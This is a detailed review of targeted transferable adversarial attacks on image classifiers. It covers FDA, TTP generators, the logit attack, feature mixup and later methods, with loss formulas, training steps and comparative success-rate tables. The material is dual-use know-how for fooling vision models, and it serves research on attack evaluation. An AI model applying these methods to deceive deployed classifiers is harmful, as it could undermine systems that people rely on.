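All three simple attacks beat FDA on both victims. Even cross-entropy's 3.5-point lead on DenseNet121 is too large to be sampling error, which is about one point for a difference between two sets of 4,000 images. That lead could still come from small differences in set-up, such as the step size, but the logit attack's leads of 18 and 26 points are harder to explain that way. A fifth layer would probably not have closed the gap, since the fourth added only 1.8 points on DenseNet121.

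The two cross-entropy attacks in the table use the same loss and number of steps, yet one reaches 10.1% on DenseNet121 and the other 69.3%. The main known difference between them is the use of resizing and smoothing. Resizing probably explains most of the gap, because smoothing alone achieved little in the earlier tests.

From the same 10.1% starting point, FDA's additions gain 56 points, and resizing and smoothing gain 59. This is good evidence that an attacker can gain as much from resizing and smoothing as from thousands of trained classifiers. FDA's design allows the two to be added, but nobody tested that combination, so we don't know whether the classifiers would still help an attacker who already uses resizing and smoothing.

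Unbounded results also predict results at ε = 16 poorly. On DenseNet121, Po+Trip beats the logit loss by 4 points without a perturbation budget but loses to it by 18 points with one. An attack that starts from noise has no original object to hide and doesn't have to fit the target's features into faint changes. FDA's second term rewards movement away from the original image, so it serves little purpose there. Zhao, Liu and Larson accept that images made this way may have little practical use, but argue that the unbounded setting isolates transferability better because the source image and the budget no longer affect the result.

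### What the bounded results suggest

No published study appears to compare FDA and the logit attack directly at ε = 16, so the nearest substitute is to compare figures from the two papers. For each pair of models, FDA's figures come from 15,000 ImageNet validation images that both models classified correctly, with five random targets per image. The logit attack's figures come from the 1,000 competition images with their assigned targets. All figures are targeted success rates in percent.

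| Surrogate → victim | Five-layer FDA with cross-entropy, 10 steps | Logit, 20 steps | Logit, 300 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | 57.9 | 29.3 | 72.5 | 42.6 |
| ResNet50 → VGG16 | 43.5 | 24.0 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| DenseNet121 → ResNet50 | 50.1 | 17.2 | 43.7 | 19.4 |
| DenseNet121 → VGG16 | 48.0 | 13.5 | 38.7 | 10.9 |

With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the logit attack is well ahead after 300 steps. With DenseNet121, the feature distribution attack (FDA) is ahead of the logit attack by 6 and 9 points after only 10 steps. FDA also beats 300 steps of plain cross-entropy in every row, which is the reverse of the unbounded result.

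The attacks were tested on different images, so a gap of 6 or 9 points is weak evidence that one is better. Still, these figures don't support a general claim that simple attacks beat FDA at ε = 16. FDA also seems much more successful in its first few steps, since it scores roughly two to four times as high after 10 steps as the logit attack does after 20.

It is unclear how much FDA would gain from 300 steps. It might stall early because the gradient of its main loss fades, but replacing its cross-entropy term with the logit loss and adding random resizing might improve it considerably.

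No later reimplementation with a matched budget seems to exist, and the missing code does not fully explain why. Inkawhich and colleagues describe the small classifiers, their training settings, the chosen layers and the weights in the loss. A five-layer attack from ResNet50 would need only 50 classifiers under the ten-target protocol.

Later work mostly uses methods that require no training. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes FDA and TTP as hard to use in practice because they need training data and auxiliary networks. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (2024) compares its method with ten others at 300 steps. The comparison omits FDA but includes clean feature mixup, which also works on inner features without needing extra training data.

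### When the surrogate and victim learn from different data

FDA's advantage in transferring between models trained on different images has not been retested. Inkawhich and colleagues built two 15-class datasets from ImageNet that shared ten broad classes, such as bird and snake, but no images. They trained a ResNet50 on one and a DenseNet121 on the other. FDA with five layers and cross-entropy reached the target 63.1% of the time, against 11.7% for the momentum attack and 16.6% with SGM. These baselines again ran for only 10 steps without resizing, so the size of the gap means little.

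A related test gives a better reason to expect some of the advantage to remain. When the surrogate covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the victim covered only 15, adding cross-entropy to five-layer FDA lowered its success from 45.5% to 36.3% on one of the two datasets, and by a similar amount on the other. Inkawhich and colleagues think the two models' decision boundaries differed too much for the surrogate's output to be useful. The logit attack relies entirely on that output, so it may have the same weakness. If the small classifiers are worth training at all, it is probably for attacking victims whose classes differ this much from the surrogate's.

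## Target-class generators against the logit attack

TTP can be tested more directly than FDA because Naseer and colleagues published its code and a set of trained generators. Anyone can run these generators and an iterative attack on the same images, with the same perturbation budget and victim models. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in 2021 with their logit attack, at ε = 16 and ε = 8.

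### How TTP trains a generator

Take the class goose as an example. The 50,000 source pictures can show anything, the 1,300 target pictures all show geese, and the surrogate's weights stay fixed throughout. As Naseer and colleagues describe it, each training step goes like this:

1. Pick a random batch of source pictures x and a random batch of goose pictures.
2. Make an augmented copy x̃ of each source picture by randomly rotating it, cropping and resizing it, flipping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey.
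3. Pass x and x̃ through the generator G, which returns a full new picture for each one, with no limit on the changes.
4. Smooth the new pictures and clip them to within ε of the pictures that went in.
5. Feed the clipped pictures and the goose pictures to the surrogate.
6. Adjust the generator's weights so that the surrogate's outputs for the clipped pictures move closer to its outputs for the geese.

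Training makes 20 passes through the source pictures. Step 4 uses the formula

x′ = clip(min(x + ε, max(W ∗ G(x), x − ε)))

The smoothing operator W replaces each value in the new picture with a weighted average over a 3 × 3 block of pixels. The rest of the formula keeps each value within ε of the source picture and within the valid pixel range. For example, if a pixel's red value is 120 in the source picture and 200 in the smoothed output, it becomes 136 in the altered picture at ε = 16. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate or the goose images.

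Step 6 minimises the sum of three losses. The main one compares class probabilities. In a batch of N pictures, let p_ij be the surrogate's probability of class j for the i-th altered picture, and q_ij its probability of class j for the i-th goose picture. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

KL(P‖Q) = (1/N) · Σ_i Σ_j p_ij · log(p_ij / q_ij)

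It is zero when the probabilities agree. Swapping P and Q changes its value, so TTP adds both directions:

L = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)

If the surrogate assigns a real goose picture 90% goose and 10% swan, and an altered picture 50% each, L is about 0.88. L falls to zero when the altered picture also gets 90% goose and 10% swan. Naseer and colleagues call this distribution matching, though the formula compares each altered picture only with the goose picture at the same position in the batch.

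L_aug applies the same formula to the augmented copies. The remaining loss, L_sim, compares relationships within a batch. Write D(x) for the surrogate's list of logits for picture x, and t_i for the i-th goose picture. TTP computes two tables of cosine similarities:

A_ij = D(x′_i) · D(x̃′_j) / (‖D(x′_i)‖ · ‖D(x̃′_j)‖)

B_ij = D(t_i) · D(t_j) / (‖D(t_i)‖ · ‖D(t_j)‖)

A softmax turns each row into proportions that add up to one, written Ā and B̄, and the loss is again a KL divergence in both directions:

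L_sim = Σ B̄_ij · log(B̄_ij / Ā_ij) + Σ Ā_ij · log(Ā_ij / B̄_ij)

It is small when the altered pictures resemble their augmented counterparts, in the surrogate's output, about as much as goose pictures resemble one another.

The released training script, *train.py*, computes L_sim differently, dividing every dot product in a batch by one shared total instead of by the lengths of the two vectors. With the default batch of 20 pictures, the entries are about 20 times smaller than true cosines, the softmax makes every row almost flat, and L_sim shrinks roughly 400-fold. The loss therefore contributes very little when a generator is trained with this script. Naseer and colleagues report that L_sim improved their results, so they may have used different code for the paper.

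With the augmented copies, TTP generators trained on ResNet50 reached the target on VGG16 78.8% of the time, averaged over the ten classes, up from 63.5% without them. The success rate for hippopotamus rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while the rate for parachute, already 89.4%, hardly changed.

Naseer and colleagues think that augmentation teaches the generator patterns that survive the different ways models process an image. This doesn't quite fit TTP's training steps, which transform the source picture before the generator receives it but never transform the finished perturbation. The logit attack, by contrast, resizes the altered picture itself. Augmentation more likely helps TTP by training the generator on more varied pictures.

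### The original results

Naseer and colleagues tested their generators at ε = 16 with the larger version of the ten-target protocol. These are the targeted success rates in percent with ResNet50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | ResNet152 | ResNet50 (the surrogate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 1.38 | 0.92 | 1.86 | 93.74 |
| Momentum | 3.37 | 1.58 | 3.39 | 98.76 |
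| Random resizing | 15.47 | 9.14 | 12.45 | 99.01 |
| Random resizing and smoothing | 2.12 | 0.79 | 1.47 | 88.91 |
| Po+Trip | 19.43 | 12.01 | 14.41 | 99.22 |
| GAP (generator) | 71.72 | 58.47 | 64.89 | 96.81 |
| CDA (generator) | 73.57 | 64.58 | 70.30 | 96.30 |
| TTP (generator) | 81.64 | 78.15 | 80.56 | 97.02 |

On DenseNet121, TTP beat the iterative attack with random resizing by 66 points, 81.64% against 15.47%. That iterative attack is the one in the table most similar to the logit attack, so its settings matter. It used cross-entropy loss, the default for this kind of attack. Naseer and colleagues give no step count for these runs, which used default settings, but in their preprint Zhao and colleagues describe the results as coming from "limited iterations", which usually meant 20 steps or fewer.

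The table suggests that the baselines ran too briefly or with poor settings. The basic attack missed its target on 6% of images even on ResNet50, the model it was optimising against, whereas the attacks that Zhao and colleagues ran for 300 steps always succeeded on the surrogate. Smoothing also cut the success rate of random resizing from 15.47% to 2.12%, although it helped in Zhao and colleagues' tests. They used a small smoothing window, whereas the default window, which is meant for adversarially trained victims, was probably too wide here.

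GAP, one of the two older generators, is trained with plain cross-entropy and needs no pictures of the target class, yet it reached 71.72% on DenseNet121. That is 56 points above random resizing, which uses the same loss and also needs no target-class pictures. TTP is 66 points above random resizing, so its matching losses, augmentation and smoothing can account for only the remaining ten.

TTP's additions made a much larger difference with a weaker surrogate. From VGG19 to DenseNet121, GAP reached 16.19%, CDA 16.26% and TTP 45.77%. From DenseNet121 to ResNet50, GAP reached 47.85%, CDA 54.28% and TTP 68.72%. Random resizing reached 3.10% and 9.06% on the same two pairs.

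Two further tests varied TTP's training pictures and target classes. Generators trained on 50,000 paintings instead of photographs succeeded slightly more often on DenseNet121 (84.76%) and slightly less often on VGG19 (73.09%), so the training pictures need not resemble the pictures under attack. Naseer and colleagues also trained ResNet50 generators for 100 target classes, one from each of 100 groups of ten. Average success fell to 77.48% on DenseNet121 and 69.55% on VGG19, which suggests that the usual ten targets are a little easier than most.

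Naseer and colleagues concluded on their project page that optimising on a single image "inherently lacks the ability to model global perturbations", by which they mean patterns that push almost any image towards the target class.

### The 2021 rematch

In their ten-target test on the competition images, Zhao and colleagues gave each attack either ResNet50 alone or an ensemble of four ResNets (18, 50, 101 and 152 layers deep) to work with. TTP used these models to train its generators, and the logit attack used them to optimise each image for 300 steps. The victims were DenseNet121 and a VGG16 with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's features. All figures are targeted success rates in percent:

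| Surrogate → victim | TTP, ε = 16 | Logit, ε = 16 | TTP, ε = 8 | Logit, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → DenseNet121 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 37.5 | 44.5 |
| ResNet50 → VGG16 | 78.6 | 72.5 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Four ResNets → DenseNet121 | 92.9 | 99.4 | 63.2 | 92.6 |
| Four ResNets → VGG16 | 89.6 | 97.7 | 66.2 | 87.0 |

The test of TTP at ε = 16 was fair. Its 79.6% on DenseNet121 is close to the 81.64% that Naseer and colleagues measured on far more images, and its 92.9% from the ensemble is close to their 94.39%.

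At that budget, TTP still leads by 3.7 and 6.1 points when both attacks use only ResNet50 as a surrogate. The leads are probably real for these ten classes, because each underlying figure averages about 10,000 attempts, but they are far smaller than the original 66 points. With four surrogates, the logit attack leads by 6.5 and 8.1 points.

The preprint tested only ε = 16, where TTP averaged 85.2% and the logit attack averaged 86.4%. TTP won two of the four comparisons behind these averages, and the logit attack won the other two by larger margins. The published version dropped the averages and added ε = 8, where the logit attack clearly won three of the four comparisons and the two attacks were level in the fourth.

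Its abstract also made a stronger claim than the preprint's, changing "competitive" results to "even better results" than resource-intensive attacks. The table supports the stronger claim for ε = 8 and for ensembles, but not for a single surrogate at ε = 16, the setting in which TTP became known.

### Does a small budget cut off TTP's patterns?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of perturbation TTP makes. Before clipping, its generators produce pictures full of recognisable pieces of the target class. For the class snowmobile, for example, the generators Naseer and colleagues trained on DenseNet121 drew the vehicle's blades, and those trained on DenseNet169 drew a background of pine trees. Without a limit on its perturbation budget, the logit attack also produces target-like patterns, but they are less clear. If TTP depends more on such patterns, a small budget should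 hurt it more, because less of each pattern fits into the image.

Zhao and colleagues tested this prediction at ε = 8, and it held in the single-surrogate comparisons. Halving the perturbation budget lowered TTP's success rate by 42 points on DenseNet121 and 32 on VGG16, and the logit attack's by 31 and 26. TTP had started with higher success rates but ended level with the logit attack or behind it.

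The ensemble results are weaker support than TTP's 29-point deficit on DenseNet121 at ε = 8 suggests. TTP already trailed the logit attack at ε = 16, but the gap was hard to see because success rates were near 100%. Failure rates show it more clearly. On DenseNet121 at ε = 16, TTP failed on 7.1% of attempts and the logit attack on 0.6%, so TTP failed about twelve times as often. At ε = 8, TTP failed on 36.8% and the logit attack on 7.4%, or about five times as often. On VGG16, the ratio also fell, from 4.5 to 2.6.

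The ensemble gap therefore needs its own explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP learns the target's features well enough from a single surrogate and has less to gain from three more. Another possibility is that generators fail on some images even against their surrogates, which leaves little room to do better on unseen models. Naseer and colleagues' ensemble generators reached the target on only 96.67% of images on ResNet50, one of the surrogates, and on 94.39% on DenseNet121, which was not. The logit attack doesn't have this limit because it works on each image separately until it succeeds.

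Zhao and colleagues ran another experiment that bears on the role of patterns, though it had a different purpose. They ran the logit attack on a plain grey picture for 300 steps at ε = 16, then added the resulting perturbation unchanged to all 1,000 test images. Averaged over all 1,000 target classes, ResNet50 predicted the target class 22.8% of the time, DenseNet121 21.8% and VGG16 65.9%. These rates appear to be for the model used to compute the perturbation, so they are not evidence of transfer. But they show that optimising on a single picture can produce a pattern that works on many others, contrary to the claim on the TTP project page.

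The same numbers weakly support the pattern-based explanation. VGG16 is much easier to fool with a fixed pattern than DenseNet121, and TTP also kept more of its ε = 16 success rate on VGG16 when ε was reduced to 8 (59%, against 47% on DenseNet121). However, the logit attack also kept slightly more of its success rate on VGG16, so part of the difference comes from the victim.

### Were the generators trained for ε = 8?

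A generator that was never trained for the smaller budget could produce the same drop. The logit attack computes a new perturbation for each budget, so at ε = 8 it optimizes over changes of at most 8. TTP applies its budget by clipping the generator's output, so an attacker can train a generator at one budget and clip its output to another. The pixel that went from 120 to 136 at ε = 16 then goes to 128. If the raw output differs from the source picture by more than 16 almost everywhere, as the published examples suggest, clipping at 8 gives the same perturbation at half strength.

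Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the generators for ε = 8, but they probably didn't. The evaluation command on the TTP project page takes ε as a separate option, and the generator file names list the surrogate, source pictures, training pass and target class, but not ε. Naseer and colleagues released the training script in July 2021, after the preprint with the ε = 16 results appeared, so those results almost certainly came from the ready-made generators. Retraining for ε = 8 would have required twenty new generators, ten for ResNet50 and ten for the ensemble. Zhao and colleagues would also have had to rewrite the public script for the ensemble, because it accepts only one surrogate at a time.

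It is less clear that clipping put TTP at a disadvantage. The default training budget in *train.py* is 10. If Naseer and colleagues trained the released generators at that setting, ε = 8 was closer to the training budget than ε = 16, and the repeat comparison at ε = 8 was reasonably fair. But the script's defaults are a poor guide to what they ran, since the default learning rate is twice the one in the paper and the default source images are paintings.

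Results at a larger budget don't settle the question either. On the smaller version of the ten-target protocol, doubling ε from 16 to 32 raised TTP's success on DenseNet121 only from 84.4% to 87.0%, while random resizing rose from 16.2% to 26.0%. A budget of 16 may already have been enough for TTP, or its generators may never have learned to use a larger one. Training a set of generators at ε = 8 and comparing them with the logit attack would distinguish between these explanations, but neither group reports this test. Without it, the comparison at ε = 8 is good evidence that the available TTP generators lose their lead at that budget, but weaker evidence that generators in general must.

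### Two easy victims

The choice of models probably favoured the logit attack. The comparison with TTP used ResNet50 as the surrogate and DenseNet121 and VGG16 as the victims, the two pairs on which the logit attack had done best in its original single-surrogate tests with random targets. In those tests, it reached only 9.4% on Inception-v3 from the same surrogate. The comparison left out Inception-v3 and transformer models such as Swin, so it couldn't show whether a generator does better where the logit attack is weak. The choice of models may also have helped TTP, because both victims use batch normalisation, and Naseer and colleagues found that TTP transfers better to models that have it.

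The repeat comparison also didn't test weak surrogates. TTP reached 45.77% from VGG19 to DenseNet121, far above the logit attack's 13.2% from VGG16 with random targets. The surrogates, images and target protocols all differ, so the size of that gap is uncertain. But on the ResNet50-to-DenseNet121 pair, switching from random to ten fixed targets raised the logit attack's success rate by only 3.4 points, so the target protocol is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

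### Training the same generator with a different loss

The rematch changed two things at once, because the logit attack and TTP also use different losses. Weng and colleagues helped to separate them in 2023. They trained TTP's generator with cross-entropy in place of all three of its losses and kept the other settings the same. They also tried cross-entropy with T = 5, the calibration that had helped their iterative attacks. The surrogate was ResNet50, ε was 16, and the test used the same ten targets and 49,950 images per target as the original TTP experiments:

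| Training loss | ResNet50 (the surrogate) | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 | WideResNet | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP's losses | 97.02 | 78.15 | 81.64 | 80.56 | 78.25 | 83.12 |
| Cross-entropy | 97.15 | 70.44 | 78.96 | 76.22 | 78.24 | 80.20 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 99.18 | 86.65 | 90.55 | 90.30 | 93.22 | 91.98 |

Cross-entropy with T = 5 averaged 91.98% across the surrogate and four victims, against 83.12% for TTP's own losses. The difference was larger on the victims alone, at 90.2% against 79.7%. With paintings as source pictures, the victims' averages were 87.4% and 77.5%.

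The figures for TTP's losses are identical to those Naseer and colleagues published, so Weng and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the generators. Small differences in set-up could therefore account for part of the gap. They can't explain why cross-entropy with a temperature of T = 5 beat ordinary cross-entropy by 14 points on the victim models, since Weng and colleagues trained both versions themselves.

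Ordinary cross-entropy came surprisingly close to TTP's losses, and the formulas suggest why. One direction of the KL divergence expands, for a single pair of pictures, to

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q_j · log q_j − Σ q_j · log p_j

The generator can't change the first sum, which depends only on the goose picture. If the surrogate classifies this picture as a goose with full confidence, q is 1 for goose and 0 for everything else, and the second part reduces to −log p_goose, which is ordinary cross-entropy. The 1,300 goose pictures come from the ImageNet training set, which the surrogate has already learned to classify, so its confidence will often be close to 1. The surrogate's weights already contain much of the information that the generator could learn from these pictures.

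Where the surrogate is less certain, matching discourages the generator from exceeding the real picture's confidence. The gradient of KL(Q‖P) with respect to the goose logit is p_goose − q_goose, so it vanishes once the surrogate gives the altered picture the same goose probability as the real one. Raising that probability further increases the loss. In the earlier example, where the real picture had 90% goose, moving the altered picture from 90% to 99% increases L from 0 to about 0.22. Yet iterative attacks transfer better when the surrogate's output is more extreme. Cross-entropy never penalises extra confidence, and with T = 5 its gradient stays useful for much longer. Weng and colleagues didn't track the logits during generator training, so this explanation remains untested.

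The swap also helps explain why TTP beat GAP, which also trains on cross-entropy. Across the four victim models, GAP averaged 64.2% in the original experiments, the TTP generator with ordinary cross-entropy averaged 76.0%, and full TTP averaged 79.7%. Something other than the matching losses therefore accounts for about 12 of the 15.5 points between GAP and TTP. The most likely cause is the augmented copies, assuming they were among the settings that Weng and colleagues left unchanged.

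An ablation by Naseer and colleagues seems to contradict this. They transferred attacks from ResNet50 to a much harder victim, a VGG16 trained on images repainted in artistic styles. With the main matching loss alone, their generator succeeded more than twice as often as GAP or CDA. But those are separate methods, not the same generator trained with a different loss. Weng and colleagues tested only ordinary victims, so matching may still help more on hard ones.

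Another comparison of losses also suggests that cross-entropy limits generators. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, trained generators and fixed perturbations at ε = 10 with three targeted losses. The best was a margin loss, which raises the target's logit above its highest rival. The other two, both forms of cross-entropy, performed about the same as each other. This is expected, because CDA's form, as they write it for targeted attacks, only adds a term that depends on the unaltered picture, which the generator can't influence. They also found that the choice of training pictures barely mattered. Their targeted comparison didn't include TTP's matching losses.

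### What the loss does to the gap between the families

Iterative attacks gain much more from a better loss than generators do. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 improved the iterative attack of Weng and colleagues by 35 points, from 42.7% to 77.8% after 300 steps, and the generator by 12, from 78.96% to 90.55%. The generator's lead therefore shrinks from about 36 points with ordinary cross-entropy (T = 1) to about 13 with T = 5. These gaps are approximate because the iterative tests used random targets and fewer images.

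A likely reason is that an iterative attack has to make the surrogate predict the target class on only one image, which it does within a few steps. After that, the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero. A generator has to do the same on 50,000 images, and some of them always remain difficult enough to supply a useful gradient. It also trains with Adam, which enlarges small gradients. An old comparison that used cross-entropy for both families could therefore look controlled and still heavily favour the generator.

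At ε = 16, the generator with the better loss reaches 90.55% on DenseNet121, again well ahead of the original logit attack's 75.9%. The 2021 comparison had shown TTP's generators nearly level with a good iterative attack, but TTP's loss was limiting their performance. Weng and colleagues didn't test the change of loss at ε = 8, with an ensemble or from a weak surrogate. The missing weak-surrogate test is important because T = 5 did worse than the logit loss when VGG16 was the surrogate for an iterative attack.

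### When target-class pictures are still necessary

If the surrogate already has a goose output, as ResNet50 does, an attacker can train a strong generator for that class without goose pictures. Training with cross-entropy at T = 5 uses only the surrogate and the source pictures, which can be paintings. This removes a common objection, that generators need data from every target class, but the attacker still has to train a new generator for each class.

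Distribution matching keeps a clear advantage when the surrogate has no output for the target class. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on MoCo, a network that learns features from unlabelled pictures and never assigns classes, so cross-entropy has no goose logit to raise. TTP can still compare the features of altered pictures with those of real geese, and in their tests the resulting generators transferred better than GAP and CDA generators trained on a labelled surrogate. The GAP and CDA generators used ordinary cross-entropy or CDA's variant of it, so the result doesn't show that unlabelled features can compete with a generator trained on a labelled surrogate with T = 5.

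## Later rematches with stronger iterative attacks and newer generators

Since the 2021 rematch, researchers have improved iterative attacks and generators separately and have seldom tested the newest of each against each other. Most papers that introduce a generator compare it with older generators and weak iterative attacks. A few studies ran strong versions of both, and their results depend heavily on the victim model.

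### Three improvements to iterative attacks

An iterative attack can find a few features early that raise the target's logit, then use its remaining steps to strengthen them. The attack fails if the victim hardly uses those features. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) proposes clean feature mixup, which is designed to prevent this by adding interference inside the surrogate.

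The attacker first passes a batch of unaltered pictures through the surrogate and stores their features from its deeper layers. At every later step, each of those layers has a 10% chance of blending in stored features:

f′ = (1 − α) · f + α · c

Here f is the layer's features for the picture under attack, and c is the stored features of a picture drawn at random from the batch. The weight α is a random number between 0 and 0.75, drawn separately for each channel (the outputs of one filter). The blend pulls the surrogate's prediction back towards the true class if c comes from the picture under attack, or towards another picture's class if c comes from that picture. A perturbation that relies on a few features often fails as a result, so the attack has to use a wider range of them.

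Byun and colleagues used the logit loss, 300 steps, ε = 16 and random targets. They combined feature mixup with RDI, the variant of random resizing that shrinks the picture back to its original size. These are the targeted success rates in percent from ResNet50:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | Average of nine victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit attack | 9.2 | 72.3 | 62.5 | 30.9 |
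| With RDI | 30.7 | 81.3 | 65.4 | 44.0 |
| With RDI and feature mixup | 65.5 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 72.0 |

The largest gain is on Inception-v3, where the original logit attack had done badly. Feature mixup also helps when Inception-v3 is the surrogate, raising the average success rate over nine victims from 4.9% with RDI alone to 32.9%. Its success rate levels off later than those of the other attacks, so results at 300 steps may understate it.

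Mixing images at the pixel level works much less well than feature mixup, reaching 37.0% compared with 61.9% in a test on ten hard victims with a lightly adversarially trained surrogate. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in their 2026 benchmark that targeted objective functions acting on inner representations consistently beat those acting on the output logits. Feature mixup needs other images, but batches of 5 work about as well as batches of 30, and the attacker can use images they already want to alter.

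The everywhere attack is based on the observation that models can rely on different parts of an altered picture when they score the target class. Zeng and colleagues used heat maps to find these regions for each model. After a cross-entropy attack on VGG16, the surrogate's regions covered only 38% of ResNet50's and 25% of Inception-v3's. The attack had in effect put features of the target class in a different part of the picture from the one the victim model relied on.

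Their remedy is to put features of the target class in many parts of the image. The attack divides the image into 16 blocks and picks nine at random at each step. For each of the nine, it makes a copy of the image with everything outside that block replaced by a flat fill. It then lowers the loss on the nine copies and the whole image together, so ten images pass through the surrogate at every step. Coverage rose to 65% on ResNet50 and 50% on Inception-v3. With random targets and ResNet50 as the surrogate, the logit attack's average over four victims rose from 38.6% to 49.7%, and feature mixup's rose from 60.9% to 69.8%.

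In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng and colleagues improve an altered picture after an ordinary attack has finished. Averaging along fine-tuning works like this:

1. Run an iterative attack for 160 steps.
2. At one of the surrogate's middle layers, measure how strongly each feature raises the target's logit, averaging over copies of the altered picture with random patches hidden.
3. Measure in the same way how strongly each feature of the original picture supports the original class, and subtract a fifth of that.
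4. For ten more steps, change the picture to strengthen the features with positive scores and weaken those with negative scores.
5. Return a weighted average of the pictures from these last steps, with later pictures counting more.

An earlier method did much the same but kept only the final picture. Zeng and colleagues found that the final steps tend to circle the edge of a region where the attack transfers well, so the average lies closer to the region's centre. The average also stays within ε because every picture used to compute it does. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the logit attack reached 70.0% without fine-tuning, 75.3% with the earlier method and 78.6% with averaging. Averaging may not account for all of the 3.3-point gain over the earlier method, because the new method also hides patches instead of single pixels and smooths the feature scores.

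### The everywhere rematch

Zeng and colleagues compared the everywhere attack with TTP and C-GSP, a generator that serves many target classes at once. They downloaded the ten TTP generators that Naseer and colleagues had trained on ResNet50, and trained a C-GSP generator for the same ten targets. Each iterative attack ran on ResNet50 for 200 steps at ε = 16 with the everywhere scheme added. All figures are targeted success rates in percent:

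| Attack | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy + everywhere | 63.3 | 58.8 | 15.1 | 23.6 | 40.2 |
| Logit + everywhere | 83.1 | 74.0 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 53.9 |
| Calibrated loss + everywhere | 83.3 | 75.4 | 23.4 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| Self-universality + everywhere | 83.1 | 74.0 | 24.7 | 36.7 | 54.6 |
| Label suppression + everywhere | 87.5 | 85.5 | 19.0 | 39.4 | 57.9 |
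| Feature mixup + everywhere | 93.7 | 90.0 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| TTP | 79.5 | 75.4 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 59.8 |
| C-GSP | 67.5 | 57.0 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 47.3 |

Self-universality adds a loss that makes the perturbation work on random crops as well as the full image. Label suppression also lowers the logits of the original class and of other classes that the surrogate ranks highly.

TTP beats the improved logit attack by six points on average, mostly because of its lead on two victim models that the 2021 rematch left out, Inception-v3 (39.8% against 22.8%) and Swin (44.6% against 35.8%). On the two victims that the rematch included, the logit attack leads by 3.6 points on DenseNet121 and trails by 1.4 on VGG16. This supports the suspicion that the earlier choice of victims favoured the logit attack.

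Combining feature mixup with the everywhere attack removes TTP's advantage on all four victims, including its 19-point lead on Inception-v3. Most of the improvement probably comes from feature mixup. Alone, it averaged 60.9% on the same victims with random targets, slightly above TTP's average on the ten fixed targets, even though the fixed targets appear to be a little easier.

The iterative attacks in this rematch could also have been stronger, because Zeng and colleagues used the original form of random resizing rather than RDI. With random targets, switching to RDI had raised the plain logit attack's success rate on Inception-v3 by 21.5 points, while adding the everywhere method had raised it by 13.2. Some of TTP's 17-point lead over the logit attack on Inception-v3 is therefore probably due to the outdated transformation. Feature mixup with RDI reached 65.5% on Inception-v3 after 300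 steps without the everywhere method, though again with random targets.

### The fine-tuning rematch at two budgets

The rematch in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* also tests ε = 8, where the 2021 rematch had found the logit attack ahead. It uses the same surrogate, ten targets and released TTP generators, but leaves out Swin and feature mixup. Each cell gives the targeted success rate in percent at ε = 8 and then at ε = 16:

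| Attack | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit + averaging | 44.8 / 78.8 | 44.4 / 75.2 | 2.7 / 23.2 | 30.6 / 59.1 |
| Calibrated loss + averaging | 44.1 / 79.8 | 44.9 / 76.4 | 2.8 / 22.6 | 30.6 / 59.6 |
| Self-universality + averaging | 45.1 / 79.3 | 45.5 / 75.7 | 3.9 / 23.3 | 31.5 / 59.4 |
| Label suppression + averaging | 48.3 / 80.5 | 47.1 / 77.7 | 3.7 / 24.4 | 33.0 / 60.9 |
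| TTP | 38.6 / 79.5 | 44.2 / 75.4 | 5.7 / 39.8 | 29.5 / 64.9 |
| C-GSP | 8.3 / 67.5 | 10.2 / 57.0 | 0.4 / 30.1 | 6.3 / 51.5 |

At ε = 16, TTP and the fine-tuned logit attack are within a point of each other on DenseNet121 and VGG16. Almost all of TTP's 5.8-point lead in the average comes from Inception-v3. At ε = 8, the logit attack leads by 6 points on DenseNet121, and the two are level on VGG16. TTP still leads on Inception-v3, but both success rates there are very low.

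Zeng and colleagues repeat the explanation from the 2021 rematch, that generators lose more of their success rate at a small budget because they rely on visible patterns. That fits the results on DenseNet121, where at ε = 8 the logit attack keeps 57% of its ε = 16 success rate and TTP keeps 49%, but not those on Inception-v3, where TTP keeps 14% and the logit attack 12%. Here too, it is unclear whether the released TTP generators were ever trained for ε = 8.

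Fine-tuning doesn't seem to explain the logit attack's lead at ε = 8. The 300-step logit attack in the 2021 rematch wasn't fine-tuned, but it did about as well as the fine-tuned version on DenseNet121 and slightly better on VGG16. It ran for more steps, so the comparison is loose, but any gain from fine-tuning at ε = 8 looks small.

C-GSP falls from 51.5% to 6.3% at ε = 8. It computes the perturbation as ε · tanh(o), where o is the network's raw output and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, whereas TTP clips its output. Lowering ε after training therefore scales down C-GSP's whole perturbation proportionally. If Zeng and colleagues reused the generator trained for ε = 16, retraining might recover some of the loss.

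The TTP results at ε = 16 are identical in the two rematches, so they count as one measurement. Both rematches use only ResNet50 as the surrogate.

### What newer generators add

Some of the newer methods train one generator per target class, as TTP does, while others train generators that serve many classes.

M3D, from *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (Zhao, Chu and colleagues, 2022), trains each generator against two copies of the surrogate. Training also updates both copies so that they still classify ordinary images correctly but their outputs differ as much as possible on altered ones. The generator learns to make both copies classify the altered images as the target class.

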